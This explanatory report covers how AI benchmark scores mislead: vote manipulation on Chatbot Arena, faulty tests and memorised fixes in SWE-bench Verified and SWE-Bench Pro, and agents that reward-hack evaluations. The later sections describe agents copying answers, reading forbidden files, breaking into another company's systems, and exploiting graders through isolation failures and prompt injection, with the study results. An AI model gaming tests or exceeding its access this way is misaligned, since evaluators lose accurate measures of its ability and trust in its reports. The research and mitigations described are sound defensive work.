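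Fleisig and colleagues found that the number of manipulated votes needed for an attack grows roughly in proportion to the total number of votes. The Arena's main text leaderboard has more than 5 million votes, so an attack that took 2,000 votes in their data would take about 100,000 on that leaderboard. The Arena's smaller leaderboards, such as those for code and search, are closer in size to their data. For ethical reasons, they did not test attacks on the live site. Their main results also assume that a dishonest voter can recognise the models, which was often but not always possible.

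The Arena has several defences against dishonest voting. It already used bot detection and limited votes from any one internet address. In July 2025, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, it introduced stronger filters that remove excess copies of very common prompts (about 10 per cent of votes) and conversations in which users try to find out a model's identity (less than 4 per cent). Since September 2025 another filter has removed votes from people with statistically unusual voting patterns. The Arena also gives less weight to battles between models that appear often, which makes the scores fairer but does not equalise access to data.

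Such filters are less useful against chosen questions, because each vote can be honest. Fleisig and colleagues suggest grouping similar questions and giving each group equal weight. Against extra models, they suggest limiting similar entries or giving more weight to wins by strong models. When they tested the latter, the largest gain from extra models fell from 15 places to 8, but the average gain rose from 2.74 places to 2.81. They knew of no leaderboard that already had protections against either attack.

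### The current rules

Singh and colleagues asked the Arena to publish every score, including those of private variants, and to cap the number of variants, for example at three per provider at a time. The Arena has adopted neither proposal. Its policy as of October 2026, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, lets providers test multiple variants anonymously, subject to the site's capacity. The Arena gives the results privately to the provider, who may withdraw a model before the test is complete. Once the test of a public model begins, nobody can stop it, and the Arena publishes the score.

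If a provider releases a model after testing it anonymously, the Arena marks the model's score as preliminary until it has enough fresh votes. The policy doesn't specify how many. In its 2025 reply, LMArena had proposed 2,000, but only for models released after more than 10 parallel tests, so the current rule covers more models.

Other changes address the Llama 4 problem. The leaderboard lists only publicly available models, except for those that appear on the Arena shortly before release. The April version of Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) already required a provider using this exception to confirm in writing that the early model is identical to the one it will release, and to release it within two weeks. If the two differ, the Arena removes the model until it can retest it.

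The rules on how often models appear have also moved towards what the critics wanted. Under the September 2025 policy, LMArena (2025) showed public models more often if they had high or uncertain scores. According to the current policy, models typically have an equal chance of appearing, with adjustments to protect the leaderboard's integrity and users' experience. The Arena still shares conversations from private tests with providers to help them improve their models. It does not require providers to disclose how many variants they tested, so a reader who sees a new preliminary score cannot tell whether it came from the only variant tested or the best of 27.

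## SWE-bench Verified and its replacement

Computer code is easier to grade than the chat replies on Chatbot Arena, because a grader can run the code and check what it does. From 2024 the standard test of this kind was SWE-bench Verified, and leading developers quoted their scores on it when they released new models. OpenAI, which had produced the test, stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026 and recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. OpenAI withdrew that recommendation five months later.

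### Bug reports and hidden tests

The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, has 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub. Each task starts from an issue, often a bug report, that somebody has already resolved. The model receives the text of the issue and the project's code from before the fix. It works as an agent that can open files, run commands and see the results over many steps. It then submits a patch, a set of changes to the code.

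OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* describes the two sets of tests that grade the patch. One set fails on the old code and passes with the human programmer's fix, so it checks whether the patch resolves the issue. The other passes both before and after the fix, so it checks whether the patch has broken anything else. The model does not see either set, and it gets credit only if every test passes.

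The first set comes from the same pull request (a proposed change to a project) as the human fix, so its tests may reject a different fix that works equally well. OpenAI found this fault in the original SWE-bench, along with vague issues and tests that could fail because of how the computer was set up. In 2024 it worked with the benchmark's creators and professional developers to remove the affected tasks. The developers reviewed 1,699 tasks, with three judging each one independently, and kept 500. Epoch AI, a research group that runs the benchmark itself, puts the number of developers at 93 on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

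### The February 2026 audit

Progress on the benchmark later slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in the six months before February 2026. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were causing the remaining failures. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they reported. The reviewers found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4 per cent).

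In 49 of these tasks the tests were too narrow, because they required details the issue did not mention. In 26 they were too wide, because they covered features the issue did not ask for. The other seven had assorted problems.

One of the narrow cases comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. It includes pyreverse, which draws diagrams of a program's structure. A user filed an issue complaining that pyreverse ignored type hints, which record what kind of value a variable holds. The programmer who fixed this put part of the new code in a function called get_annotation, and the new tests import a function with that name. That name does not appear in the issue, so a model can fix the diagrams correctly and still fail because it called its function something else. The tests would crash with an import error before checking any diagrams.

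The tests for one task from SymPy, a mathematics library, are too broad. The original programmer fixed three bugs in one pull request, but the task describes only one. Models often fixed that bug correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

The 59.4 per cent figure applies only to tasks that a strong model had struggled with. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* gave it as a share of the whole benchmark, but the 82 tasks it represents are only 16.4 per cent of the full 500. The true share could be higher, since the audit did not cover 362 of the tasks. Epoch AI had earlier estimated an error rate of 5 to 10 per cent, and now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

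If no model could pass any of the 82 tasks fairly, the highest legitimate score would be 83.6 per cent. The best model had already scored 80.9 per cent, so most further gains would have to come from tasks with faulty tests.

### Fixes that models had seen before

A model can pass a faulty test if its training data included the answer. SWE-bench's issues and fixes are public, and developers train language models on public code. OpenAI first noticed signs of contamination in its own models, for example when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. One of the tasks, from the web framework Django, requires a parameter named edit_only that the issue does not explicitly specify. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django added edit_only around version 4.1 or 4.2 and predicted that hidden tests would check the new behaviour.

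OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every task in the benchmark. GPT-5 knew the fix and had 15 turns to get the other model to reproduce it, while a judge model rated how much task-specific information each answer contained. All three models could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the issue for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash returned one task's fix, including the line numbers, when given little more than the task's identifier. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the code word for word.

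GPT-5 had the fix, so its questions could have revealed parts of it. OpenAI had a second judge model check the strongest examples for this, and people reviewed the published ones. OpenAI published one example for each model and no overall count, so the audit shows that all three developers had a problem but not how large it was.

In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave models a task's identifier and small parts of the issue, without access to the code. People then checked the answers for details that the prompt did not contain. Every model tested recalled something about more than 65 per cent of the tasks, and parts of the actual fix or tests for more than 18 per cent.

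The 18 per cent figure is better evidence of memorised answers than the 65 per cent figure, which includes cases in which the model only named the right file or function. Someone who knows Django well might guess those. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a study in which models recalled file paths from the benchmark up to 76 per cent of the time, but also got up to 53 per cent right for files from outside it.

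Chen and colleagues also disguised the projects. Their software renamed files, classes and functions consistently, so that a class called QuerySet might become LedgerSuite. It also reordered the code, rewrote parts of it without changing what it did, and reworded the issue. The bug and the tests stayed the same. Four models' scores fell by 6 to 14.4 percentage points, with the largest drop on a subset of 300 tasks that the researchers had chosen for showing the strongest signs of leakage. When they tested each change separately on three models, renaming lowered scores the most and rewording the issue hardly lowered them.

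They checked whether the disguise itself made the bugs harder by trying it on 110 tasks newer than GPT-5.4-mini. The model scored 17.3 per cent both with and without it. This is reassuring but limited evidence, because 17.3 per cent is only 19 tasks, and a drop proportional to the one on SWE-bench Verified would have been only four or five tasks.

Renaming also keeps agents from using legitimate knowledge of a project. On one Django task, an agent took 37 steps with the familiar names and 217 with the new ones, and produced the same patch. A human expert on Django would also be slower with the new names. The drop in scores therefore measures how much agents rely on familiarity with famous projects, which includes more than remembered fixes.

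### How memory beats an unfair test

Unfair tests lower scores and leaked answers raise them, but the two faults compound each other when models are compared. Suppose that 82 of the 500 tasks have tests that a model can pass only by knowing an unstated detail, such as the name get_annotation. Two models each solve 330 of the other 418 tasks. The first has never seen the fixes, so it passes none of the 82 and scores 66 per cent. The second remembers the missing detail for 40 of them and scores 74 per cent. A buyer who sees only the scores would conclude that the second model is better at programming.

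Memorized solutions raise a model's score more on unfair tasks than on fair ones, because a capable model can usually solve a fair task without them. Likewise, in the 100-question test with errors in its answer key, a system could beat a flawless programmer only by reproducing the errors. The 31 nearly impossible tasks that GPT-5.2 solved added 6.2 points to its score, slightly more than the best score had risen over the previous six months. However, OpenAI does not say that the model solved all 31 from memory, and a model can guess some missing details from the surrounding code.

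OpenAI concluded that gains on SWE-bench Verified increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training. The Decoder suggested that OpenAI may have had a strategic motive, since a contaminated benchmark can make rivals look better, especially those with open models. But OpenAI also reported the problem in its own models, and Chen and colleagues independently found similar signs of it.

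### SWE-Bench Pro

Scale AI released SWE-Bench Pro in September 2025. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,865 tasks from 41 projects. 731 tasks are public, 858 are held back for later checks on overfitting, and 276 come from start-ups' private code. The tasks are much larger than those in SWE-bench Verified. The human fixes change an average of 107 lines across four files, whereas 161 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified needed a change of only one or two lines.

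To reduce contamination, Scale AI took its public tasks only from projects with copyleft licences, which typically require anyone who distributes a modified version to share the code on the same terms. It expected the licences to discourage companies from training on the code, though they don't prevent it. In February 2026 OpenAI found some contamination in SWE-Bench Pro, but much less than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) reports that by April, OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.5 carried a note about evidence of memorisation beside the model's SWE-Bench Pro score.

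Scale AI also tried to prevent the fault in the pylint task. People wrote a list of requirements for each task and, where necessary, named the functions and classes that the tests expected. When Deng and colleagues left these additions out, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9 to 8.4 per cent. They attribute the fall to tests that accept only a narrow range of solutions. The requirements may also have helped by explaining the task better. Either way, a score can depend heavily on what the task description includes.

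OpenAI reports that the best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. The 23.3 per cent figure, from the original abstract by Deng and colleagues, understates what models could do at the time because the researchers capped spending at $2 per task. In a later version of their paper, GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting scores 25.9 per cent with the cap and 41.8 per cent in the main results. About 16 of the 57 points may therefore have come from a bigger budget.

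The software that connects a model to its tools also affects its score. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports that GPT-5.4 scored 50.5 per cent with a plain command line and 54.7 per cent with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI had reported 57.7 per cent.

### The July 2026 audit

OpenAI audited the 731 public tasks in three stages, which OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* sets out.

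1. An automated filter went through the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as suspicious.
2. AI agents investigated each flagged task several times. They could run the tests and inspect the project's files. A researcher read their summaries and made the final decision, which was that 200 tasks (27.4 per cent of the 731) were broken.
3. Separately, five experienced engineers reviewed each flagged task and formed their own view before they saw the filter's analysis. They judged 249 tasks (34.1 per cent) to be broken.

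OpenAI settled on an estimate that about 30 per cent of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation. Some tests were too strict, and others were so weak that incomplete fixes could pass. Some task descriptions were misleading or left out requirements. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example from Open Library, an online book catalogue. The description specified one space, but the hidden test required two, so a model that followed the instructions would fail.

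Given these results, a score of 80.3 per cent is hard to explain unless models were passing broken tasks. In 9.4 per cent of the benchmark's tasks, the fault the engineers picked most often was weak tests. The other broken tasks, 24.7 per cent of the benchmark, have faults that mostly make a task harder to pass. A model that failed all of those could score at most 75.3 per cent, so the best model must have passed some of them, whether it inferred the missing details, remembered them or found the fix somewhere.

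The estimate of 30 per cent could be too low, because nobody reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had passed. It could also be too high, if seeing only suspicious tasks made the engineers more likely to find fault. Ganhotra points out that others cannot easily check, because OpenAI did not publish its verdict on each task. This also prevents anyone from recalculating old scores on the sound tasks alone. OpenAI has a commercial interest in which benchmarks people use, and The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* notes that the audit coincided with the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model.

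Scale AI does not appear to have published a reply. Deng and colleagues had already acknowledged in their paper that a correct solution might fail the original tests. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro (Public Dataset)* argues that the benchmark resists contamination, and presents the private tasks as a more realistic test of how well models handle unfamiliar code. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 22.7 per cent on the public tasks and 17.8 per cent on the private ones. The gap could be due to contamination or to the private tasks being harder.

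### What came after

This time OpenAI did not name a successor but asked for new benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically to test models. The company Datacurve had already made one, DeepSWE. In June 2026, before OpenAI's audit, Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE in its Coding Agent Index because some models had copied fixes from the projects' stored history. AI Engineer (2026), a conference programme, describes DeepSWE as 113 newly written tasks with no published solution for a model to retrieve.

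The change raised Codex with GPT-5.5 from 65 to 76 points on the index, moving it past Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which had 73. Codex with GPT-5.5 had scored only 31 on SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 64 to 84 on the other tests.

DeepSWE is no longer in the index either. It was still part of version 1.5, according to Artificial Analysis' *Methodik des Coding Agent Index*, the German edition of the index's documentation. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* describes version 2.1 as the average of three newer tests, covering code changes, command-line work and questions about a project. The first, FrontierCode-AA, has 132 tasks. A patch scores zero if it fails any essential check and between 70 and 100 per cent otherwise, according to the Chinese edition, *Coding Agent Index 方法论*.

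No single test has replaced SWE-bench Verified. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a report on a scientific model, still used SWE-Bench Pro in August, with changes to stop agents from reading the answers in the project's history. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) introduces 20 very long tasks, of which leading agents solved fewer than 30 per cent. Reviewers tried to defeat its tests in advance, but each task is worth 5 percentage points, too much to separate models of similar ability. Companies also report scores on their own tests. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1 per cent on an internal benchmark, and Ganhotra objects that the company disclosed nothing about the tasks or how it had checked them.

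### Scores that are too low and too high

Datacurve tried to measure how often SWE-Bench Pro's tests are wrong in each direction. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that it drew 30 tasks at random, had ten model configurations attempt each one three times, and used a language model to judge whether each patch really solved the problem. The tests rejected 24 per cent of the correct patches and accepted 8.5 per cent of the wrong ones. If a model truly solves a share p of the tasks, its expected score is then

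score = 0.76 × p + 0.085 × (1 − p).

A model that solves 60 per cent of the tasks would score 49 per cent, and one that solves 10 per cent would score about 15 per cent. The two kinds of error balance for a model that solves about 26 per cent, so scores would be too high below that level and too low above it. A true difference of 10 points between two models would shrink to less than 7. These figures assume that the error rates are the same for every model. A model that remembers the fixes would have fewer correct patches rejected, and could score above the 76 per cent that a perfect programmer would get.

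These figures are rough because Datacurve was promoting a rival test, DeepSWE, and used a language model as the judge. It reported error rates of only 1.1 and 0.3 per cent for DeepSWE. *Veritas* (2026), however, removed one block of changes at a time from DeepSWE's reference solutions, and on 36 of 106 tasks at least one of the incomplete patches still got full marks. The two results are compatible if agents seldom leave out the parts that the tests fail to check.

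Weak tests are an old problem in automatic bug fixing. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) cites a study of an earlier benchmark in which only 11 of 84 patches that passed the tests were correct. The tools in that study could see the tests, which SWE-bench hides, so a smaller share of passing patches should be wrong on SWE-bench. But hidden tests can still miss errors, and *SWE-ABS* (2026) identifies two gaps in SWE-bench's tests. Some never run the code that the patch changes, and others run it but accept results that are only superficially right.

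### Would the maintainers accept it?

A patch can pass thorough tests and still be unusable. Open-source projects have maintainers, who review each proposed change and decide whether to merge it into the code. In March 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a study in which four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes, most of which had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. The changes came from five models, the oldest Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5, and covered 95 tasks from three projects.

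The maintainers did not know who or what had written each change. METR mixed in 47 of the original human fixes, all of which the projects had merged years before. The maintainers would have merged only 68 per cent of these, so METR divided every merge rate by 0.68. For example, if a model passes the tests on 60 per cent of tasks and the maintainers would merge its patches on 24.5 per cent, its adjusted merge rate is 24.5 / 0.68, or 36 per cent, which is 24 points below its test score. The average gap in the study was also 24 points, or 35 without the adjustment. Even after the adjustment, the maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

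Some rejected changes failed to fix the bug or broke other code, so the tests had accepted wrong answers. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. GPT-5 was notably worse in this respect than Anthropic's models. The tests were not meant to measure style, so these rejections are a failure of construct validity only if someone reads the score as the share of real issues a model can resolve.

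The comparison is not entirely fair to the models, which had one attempt, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after a review. METR therefore does not claim that the models could not write acceptable code, and thinks better prompting might solve many of the problems. The maintainers also worked without their usual automatic checks, and may have recognised some of the human fixes. If recognising those fixes made them more lenient, it would have widened the adjusted gap.

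METR also assumed that the maintainers would have rejected every patch that failed the tests. To check this, it had them review 31 failed patches from 27 tasks, and found that the tests had wrongly rejected valid patches on only one task. OpenAI found 82 faulty tasks, but the results may differ because METR's sample was small, not random and drawn from only three projects, while OpenAI deliberately looked at the hardest tasks. A maintainer might also reject a patch for its style even if the tests were wrong to fail it.

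METR says it is not claiming that benchmarks are uninformative or that people should stop using them to compare models. Its evidence on progress over time is weaker than its evidence on the gap between test scores and merge rates. Adjusted merge rates rose about 10 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the difference was only marginally significant. It shrank to 4 points, with a standard error of 12, when METR included only models that had been the best available at their release.

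## AI agents that exploit the scoring

A chatbot answering a fixed question can influence its score only through its answer, but an agent taking a benchmark such as SWE-bench can also look for the answer key, find a published solution online or alter files that the grader depends on. It therefore has many more opportunities for reward hacking, or earning the score without doing the intended task. Hamin and Edelman, writing for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, count this among the new difficulties of testing agents. NIST, the standards institute that houses the centre, gives an example from Scale AI, which found models searching the web for the answers to benchmark questions. When Scale AI blocked Hugging Face, a website that hosts many benchmarks, the models' performance fell by about 15 per cent.

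In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into another company's systems to look for the answers. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* treats this as the most famous case of reward hacking.

### Training on checkable rewards

Developers now train many models by reinforcement learning on tasks that software can check, such as writing code that must pass a set of tests. The model makes many attempts, and training makes whatever it did in the successful ones more likely. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* credits this method with many of AI's recent gains in reasoning, but notes that it can teach models to find loopholes.

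Suppose an agent tries a shortcut in 2 per cent of its attempts at a hard task, and the shortcut always passes the check. Its honest attempts succeed 5 per cent of the time. Out of 1,000 attempts, 20 earn the reward through the shortcut and 49 through honest work, so 29 per cent of the attempts that training reinforces are cheating. If honest attempts succeed only 1 per cent of the time, the share rises to 67 per cent.

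Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *CheatBench* that Anthropic rolled back a training run partly because agents had learned to game a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) compared two DeepSeek models with the same architecture and initial training. After that initial training, DeepSeek-V3 learned mainly from examples, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero went straight to reinforcement learning. Both were given realistic tasks, such as extracting records from a long log file, that they could either complete properly or bypass by exploiting a weakness in the set-up. V3 used an exploit in 0.6 per cent of runs and R1-Zero in 13.9 per cent, the highest rate of the 13 models tested. The two models' later training also differed in other ways, so reinforcement learning may not explain the whole gap.

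### Ten benchmarks and 219 flaws

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, searched for weaknesses of this kind in ten popular agent benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro and tests of web browsing and desktop computing. They built BenchJack, a program that directs a coding agent to attack a benchmark. The agent maps how the benchmark works, looks for known types of fault and then writes an attack meant to earn the highest possible score without solving any tasks. The attack must run through the benchmark's official entry point and use only information and actions available to a model during a real test.

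BenchJack found 219 flaws and got near-perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks without solving any tasks. On the tenth, AgentBench, its attack worked on fewer than 90 per cent of the tasks. Wang and colleagues sort the flaws into eight classes and provide a checklist of 30 yes-or-no questions for benchmark designers. The table gives one piece of advice from the checklist for each class.

| Design fault | What is wrong | Advice from the checklist |
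|---|---|---|
| Isolation failure | The agent and the grader share an environment | Run the grader somewhere the agent cannot reach |
| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can get hold of the reference solution | Keep answers and grading criteria out of the agent's files |
| Remote code execution | The grader runs the agent's output as code | Treat the output as data and check its format |
| Prompt injection | A language model acting as judge may obey instructions in the answer | Mark clearly where the agent's text begins and ends |
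| Weak string matching | The grader accepts answers that merely contain the right words | Require exact or nearly exact matches for short answers |
| Gaps in the scoring logic | The grader gives credit without checking the content | Submit empty answers and make sure they score zero |
| Trust in untrusted output | The grader relies on results the agent could have altered | Make test files and scoring scripts read-only |
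| Excessive permissions | The agent has powers that the task does not require | Grant only what each task needs |

To answer two of the remaining questions, designers attack their own benchmark before releasing it, reading the scoring code as if the agent controlled every input.

The total of 219 flaws is a poor guide to how vulnerable the benchmarks are. Most of the flaws affected either one task or every task, and a single flaw that affects every task can be enough for a perfect score. Isolation failure and trust in untrusted output were the most common causes of near-perfect scores.

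BenchJack was built to cheat and could study each benchmark's code beforehand, so its success does not show that published scores are false. But some are inflated. Wang and colleagues cite IQuest-Coder-V1, a coding model whose developer reported 81.4 per cent on SWE-bench. The model had copied about a quarter of its correct answers from the projects' stored history.

The researchers then had a coding agent repair the benchmarks. Almost all the original attacks stopped working, but BenchJack found new ones, and the share of exploitable tasks fell by more than half on only four benchmarks. These four had better original designs, including stronger separation between agent and grader. After up to three rounds of attack and repair, fewer than 10 per cent of their tasks were still exploitable, and BenchJack could no longer exploit any tasks in two of the four. This does not prove that they are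 secure, because Claude Code did both the attacking and the repairing and may have missed the same faults in both roles.

### Planting a shortcut

Researchers measure how often agents cheat without being asked to by planting a shortcut and counting how many agents take it. In *BaitBench*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) gave agents three kinds of prediction problem and told them to score as high as they could on a public test set. Each problem contained a shortcut that raised the score on that set but was useless on a hidden one.

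One problem can be pictured as predicting readings from devices that each read somewhat high or low:

reading = signal + device's offset + noise.

A legitimate model can predict the signal from the other data, but not each device's offset. The same devices appear in the training data and the public test, so an agent can capture the offset by averaging each device's past readings. If the offsets have a standard deviation of 2 and the noise has one of 0.5, the legitimate model's typical error is about 2.1, while averaging can bring it down to nearly 0.5. Averaging does not work on the hidden set, which contains only new devices.

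In another problem, the training data contained near-copies of the public test rows, with the same target values. In the last problem, the labels were coin flips, so an agent could reliably score above 50 per cent only by fitting the public labels.

Prasad and colleagues ran seven agents 180 times each and had two language models judge the results. On average, the judges classified 57.1 per cent of runs as reward hacking. The rate was 82.5 per cent for the device problem, 72.5 per cent for the near-copies and 16.3 per cent for the coin flips. Half the runs used a prompt that warned against duplicates, overlapping data and similar problems. The warning lowered the average rate by only 6.2 percentage points, from 60.2 to 54.0 per cent. GPT-5.4's rate fell by 24.4 points, but DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose by 8.3.

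The paper stresses that agents often recognised the shortcut, but an agent can recognise a pattern in the data without knowing that using it is wrong. DeepSeek V4 Pro described the shortcut as a successful strategy in 77.9 per cent of its reward-hacking runs and questioned its validity in only 1.1 per cent. Averaging a device's past readings is also good statistical practice for predictions about the same devices, and the basic prompt did not mention new devices. The judges were told to count a solution as reward hacking even when it resulted from ordinary optimisation of a flawed measure. BaitBench is therefore better evidence that agents' gains often fail to carry over to new data than that the agents are dishonest.

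### CheatBench and Gray Swan's test

Phan and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety designed CheatBench so that agents would have clearer reasons to see a shortcut as cheating. In one task, an interviewer will assess the agent's writing, and the grading logs include the location of another candidate's piece. The agent has cheated if it tries to read the piece, but not if it only notices the location. Other tasks involve proving theorems, designing proteins and playing chess. The overall score averages ten categories. Nine measure how often the agent tries to cheat, and the tenth measures how far it shifts its estimates towards the user's opinions.

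The September 2026 results for nine agents ranged from 11.2 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9 per cent for Grok 4.7. These are averages, and results differed widely between categories. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in five categories, but it sought a planted proof in 62 per cent of the mathematics runs, which accounted for more than half of its overall score.

In several tasks, honest work could not succeed. The writing checker passed only text that nearly matched the other candidate's, and a task about locating photographs used random coordinates unrelated to where the photographer stood. Phan and colleagues wanted success to look possible so agents would not treat the task as broken, but an honest agent would get repeated rejections. The rates therefore measure what agents do when honest work keeps failing, and are probably higher than they would be on easier tasks.

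In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted shortcuts in text games, where software could detect their use without a language model as judge. Most models used the shortcuts more often as the games became harder, for example when Wordle allowed fewer guesses. In a series of Wordle games, a model that had cheated once almost always cheated again.

The wording of the prompt also affects cheating. When Phan and colleagues added "Don't cheat!" to the prompts, GPT-6 Astra's score fell from 47.4 to 2.8 per cent and Claude Fable 5.1's from 46.0 to 13.1 per cent. Gemini 3.8 Flash's score fell less, from 74.9 to 58.9 per cent. They also repeated another researcher's chess test, in which the prompt had asked agents to beat the best chess programs. When they changed that sentence to ask about playing "with other players", GPT-6 Astra's cheating rate fell from 90 to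 15 per cent.

The software around the model can also greatly affect how often it cheats. Muse Spark 1.3 cheated in 41.6 per cent of cases with its developer's own software and 96.6 per cent with a general-purpose alternative. Thaman changed the environment, for example by putting the grader's data out of the agent's reach. This cut the exploit rate from about 6.5 to 0.8 per cent without reducing the models' success at the tasks.

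In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published a test with 25 scenarios. TechRadar reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of reward hacking, at 0.8 per cent, and that Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both had 4.1 per cent. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* puts Grok 4.7 at 50.9 per cent and Gemini 3.8 Flash at 62.8 per cent.

Gray Swan argues that even a low rate of cheating matters, because agents get many chances to cheat each day. If an agent gets 100 chances a day and independently takes each with a probability of 0.8 per cent, it will cheat at least once on 55 per cent of days.

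### The same models on different tests

Four models took both BaitBench and the full set of games that Roth and colleagues built.

| Model | BaitBench | Hack-Verifiable games |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.4% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.2% | 20.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 50.0% | 8.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.8% | 19.0% |

The two tests agree on the order of only three of the six pairs, the number expected by chance. Kimi K2.5's low rate on BaitBench is also misleading, because the model logged no experiments in more than half of its runs. Its rate in the other runs was 46.8 per cent.

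Rates differ just as much between methods within the games. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read a hidden solution in 1.8 per cent of trials but exploited bugs in the game's code in 36 per cent. Model families may also differ in the methods they use. In cybersecurity tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, GPT-5 models mostly searched the internet or attacked other systems, whereas Claude models got around the restrictions of their test environment, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. A benchmark with only one kind of shortcut would therefore favour some families over others.

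CheatBench and Gray Swan's test are more consistent with each other.

| Model | CheatBench | Gray Swan |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11.2% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 74.9% | 62.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 77.9% | 50.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (CheatBench), 5.2 (Gray Swan) | 46.0% | 4.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra (CheatBench), 6.2 (Gray Swan) | 47.4% | 0.8% |

Both tests show Claude Opus 5.5 cheating far less than Gemini 3.8 Flash or Grok 4.7, so a very large difference on one test probably isn't specific to that test. The lower figures for the newer Fable and Astra models are harder to interpret. Their developers may have made them more honest, or Gray Swan's scenarios may make the rules clearer. Adding two words had already reduced the older Astra's figure on CheatBench to 2.8 per cent.

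A single rate also combines an agent's ability to find shortcuts with its willingness to use them. An agent that finds 90 per cent of the shortcuts and uses half of them has a rate of 45 per cent, so it looks less honest than an agent that finds only 40 per cent but uses them all. Phan and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro discovered fewer of the planted clues than newer models and acted on fewer of those they discovered, so part of the older models' advantage came from being worse at searching.

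Researchers also differ in what they count as cheating. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) describes an audit of Cybench, a set of computer-security puzzles, which found that agents had cheated in 16 of 464 successful attempts, or 3.4 per cent. The paper itself uses a broader count that includes failed attempts to cheat and web searches that name the puzzle or the contest it came from. NIST counted only puzzles that an agent had solved with an answer from the internet, and found three cases for GPT-5, one for o3 and none for the other models it checked. Nobody had planted bait in Cybench, so the counts from the audit and NIST may be closer to what happens in an ordinary evaluation, though they miss unsuccessful cheating.

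The tests measure how a particular model, running in particular software, responds to a particular opportunity to cheat, and given all this, it is doubtful that they measure a single, stable tendency to cheat.

### A file that no rule forbids

CheatBench's writing task does not forbid agents from reading the other candidate's piece. Phan and colleagues still count reading it as cheating, arguing that a job interviewer can expect independent work without listing every prohibited action. They add that an explicit ban would turn the task into a test of following instructions and would hint that someone was checking.

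People often want agents to search through files and reuse what they find. A programmer who asks for a working function may be happy to get one that a colleague has already written. CheatBench's writing task tells agents to match or beat another candidate's submission, so some might take reading it to be part of the job. CheatBench also counts an agent as cheating even if it openly says that it read the submission, although the user could then discount the result.

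In at least one case, the agent's reasoning shows that it knew it was acting improperly. Claude Opus 5 was designing a protein for a manager who would assess its abilities, and the checker had rejected seven designs. The model wrote that using a colleague's work would misrepresent its capabilities and that it should not look at the colleague's files, then opened them with its next command.

Other researchers define cheating differently. AISI, the British institute, counts behaviour as cheating if a model goes outside the scope of the task or breaks an explicit rule. Roth and colleagues count any reading of a hidden solution as cheating. BaitBench's instructions forbid agents to use the test labels, but its judges treated reading them as reward hacking only if it affected the submitted solution, so an agent can break a written rule without being counted as a cheat. CheatBench, by contrast,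 can count behaviour as cheating even when it breaks no written rule.

If the aim is to measure ability, a score that came from an answer file is invalid even if no rule forbade reading the file. A claim that the model is dishonest needs more evidence, such as a clear instruction against reading the file, an attempt by the model to hide what it did, or a statement like the one Claude Opus 5 made.

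### Honesty scores as targets

Developers already use such tests to promote their models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* calls the model the company's most aligned and refers to a new evaluation modelled on the July incident. Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, hopes its public results will start a "race to the top" on safety, according to *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Such a race would reward developers for making agents more honest, but also for training them to leave suspicious files alone in situations resembling the test.

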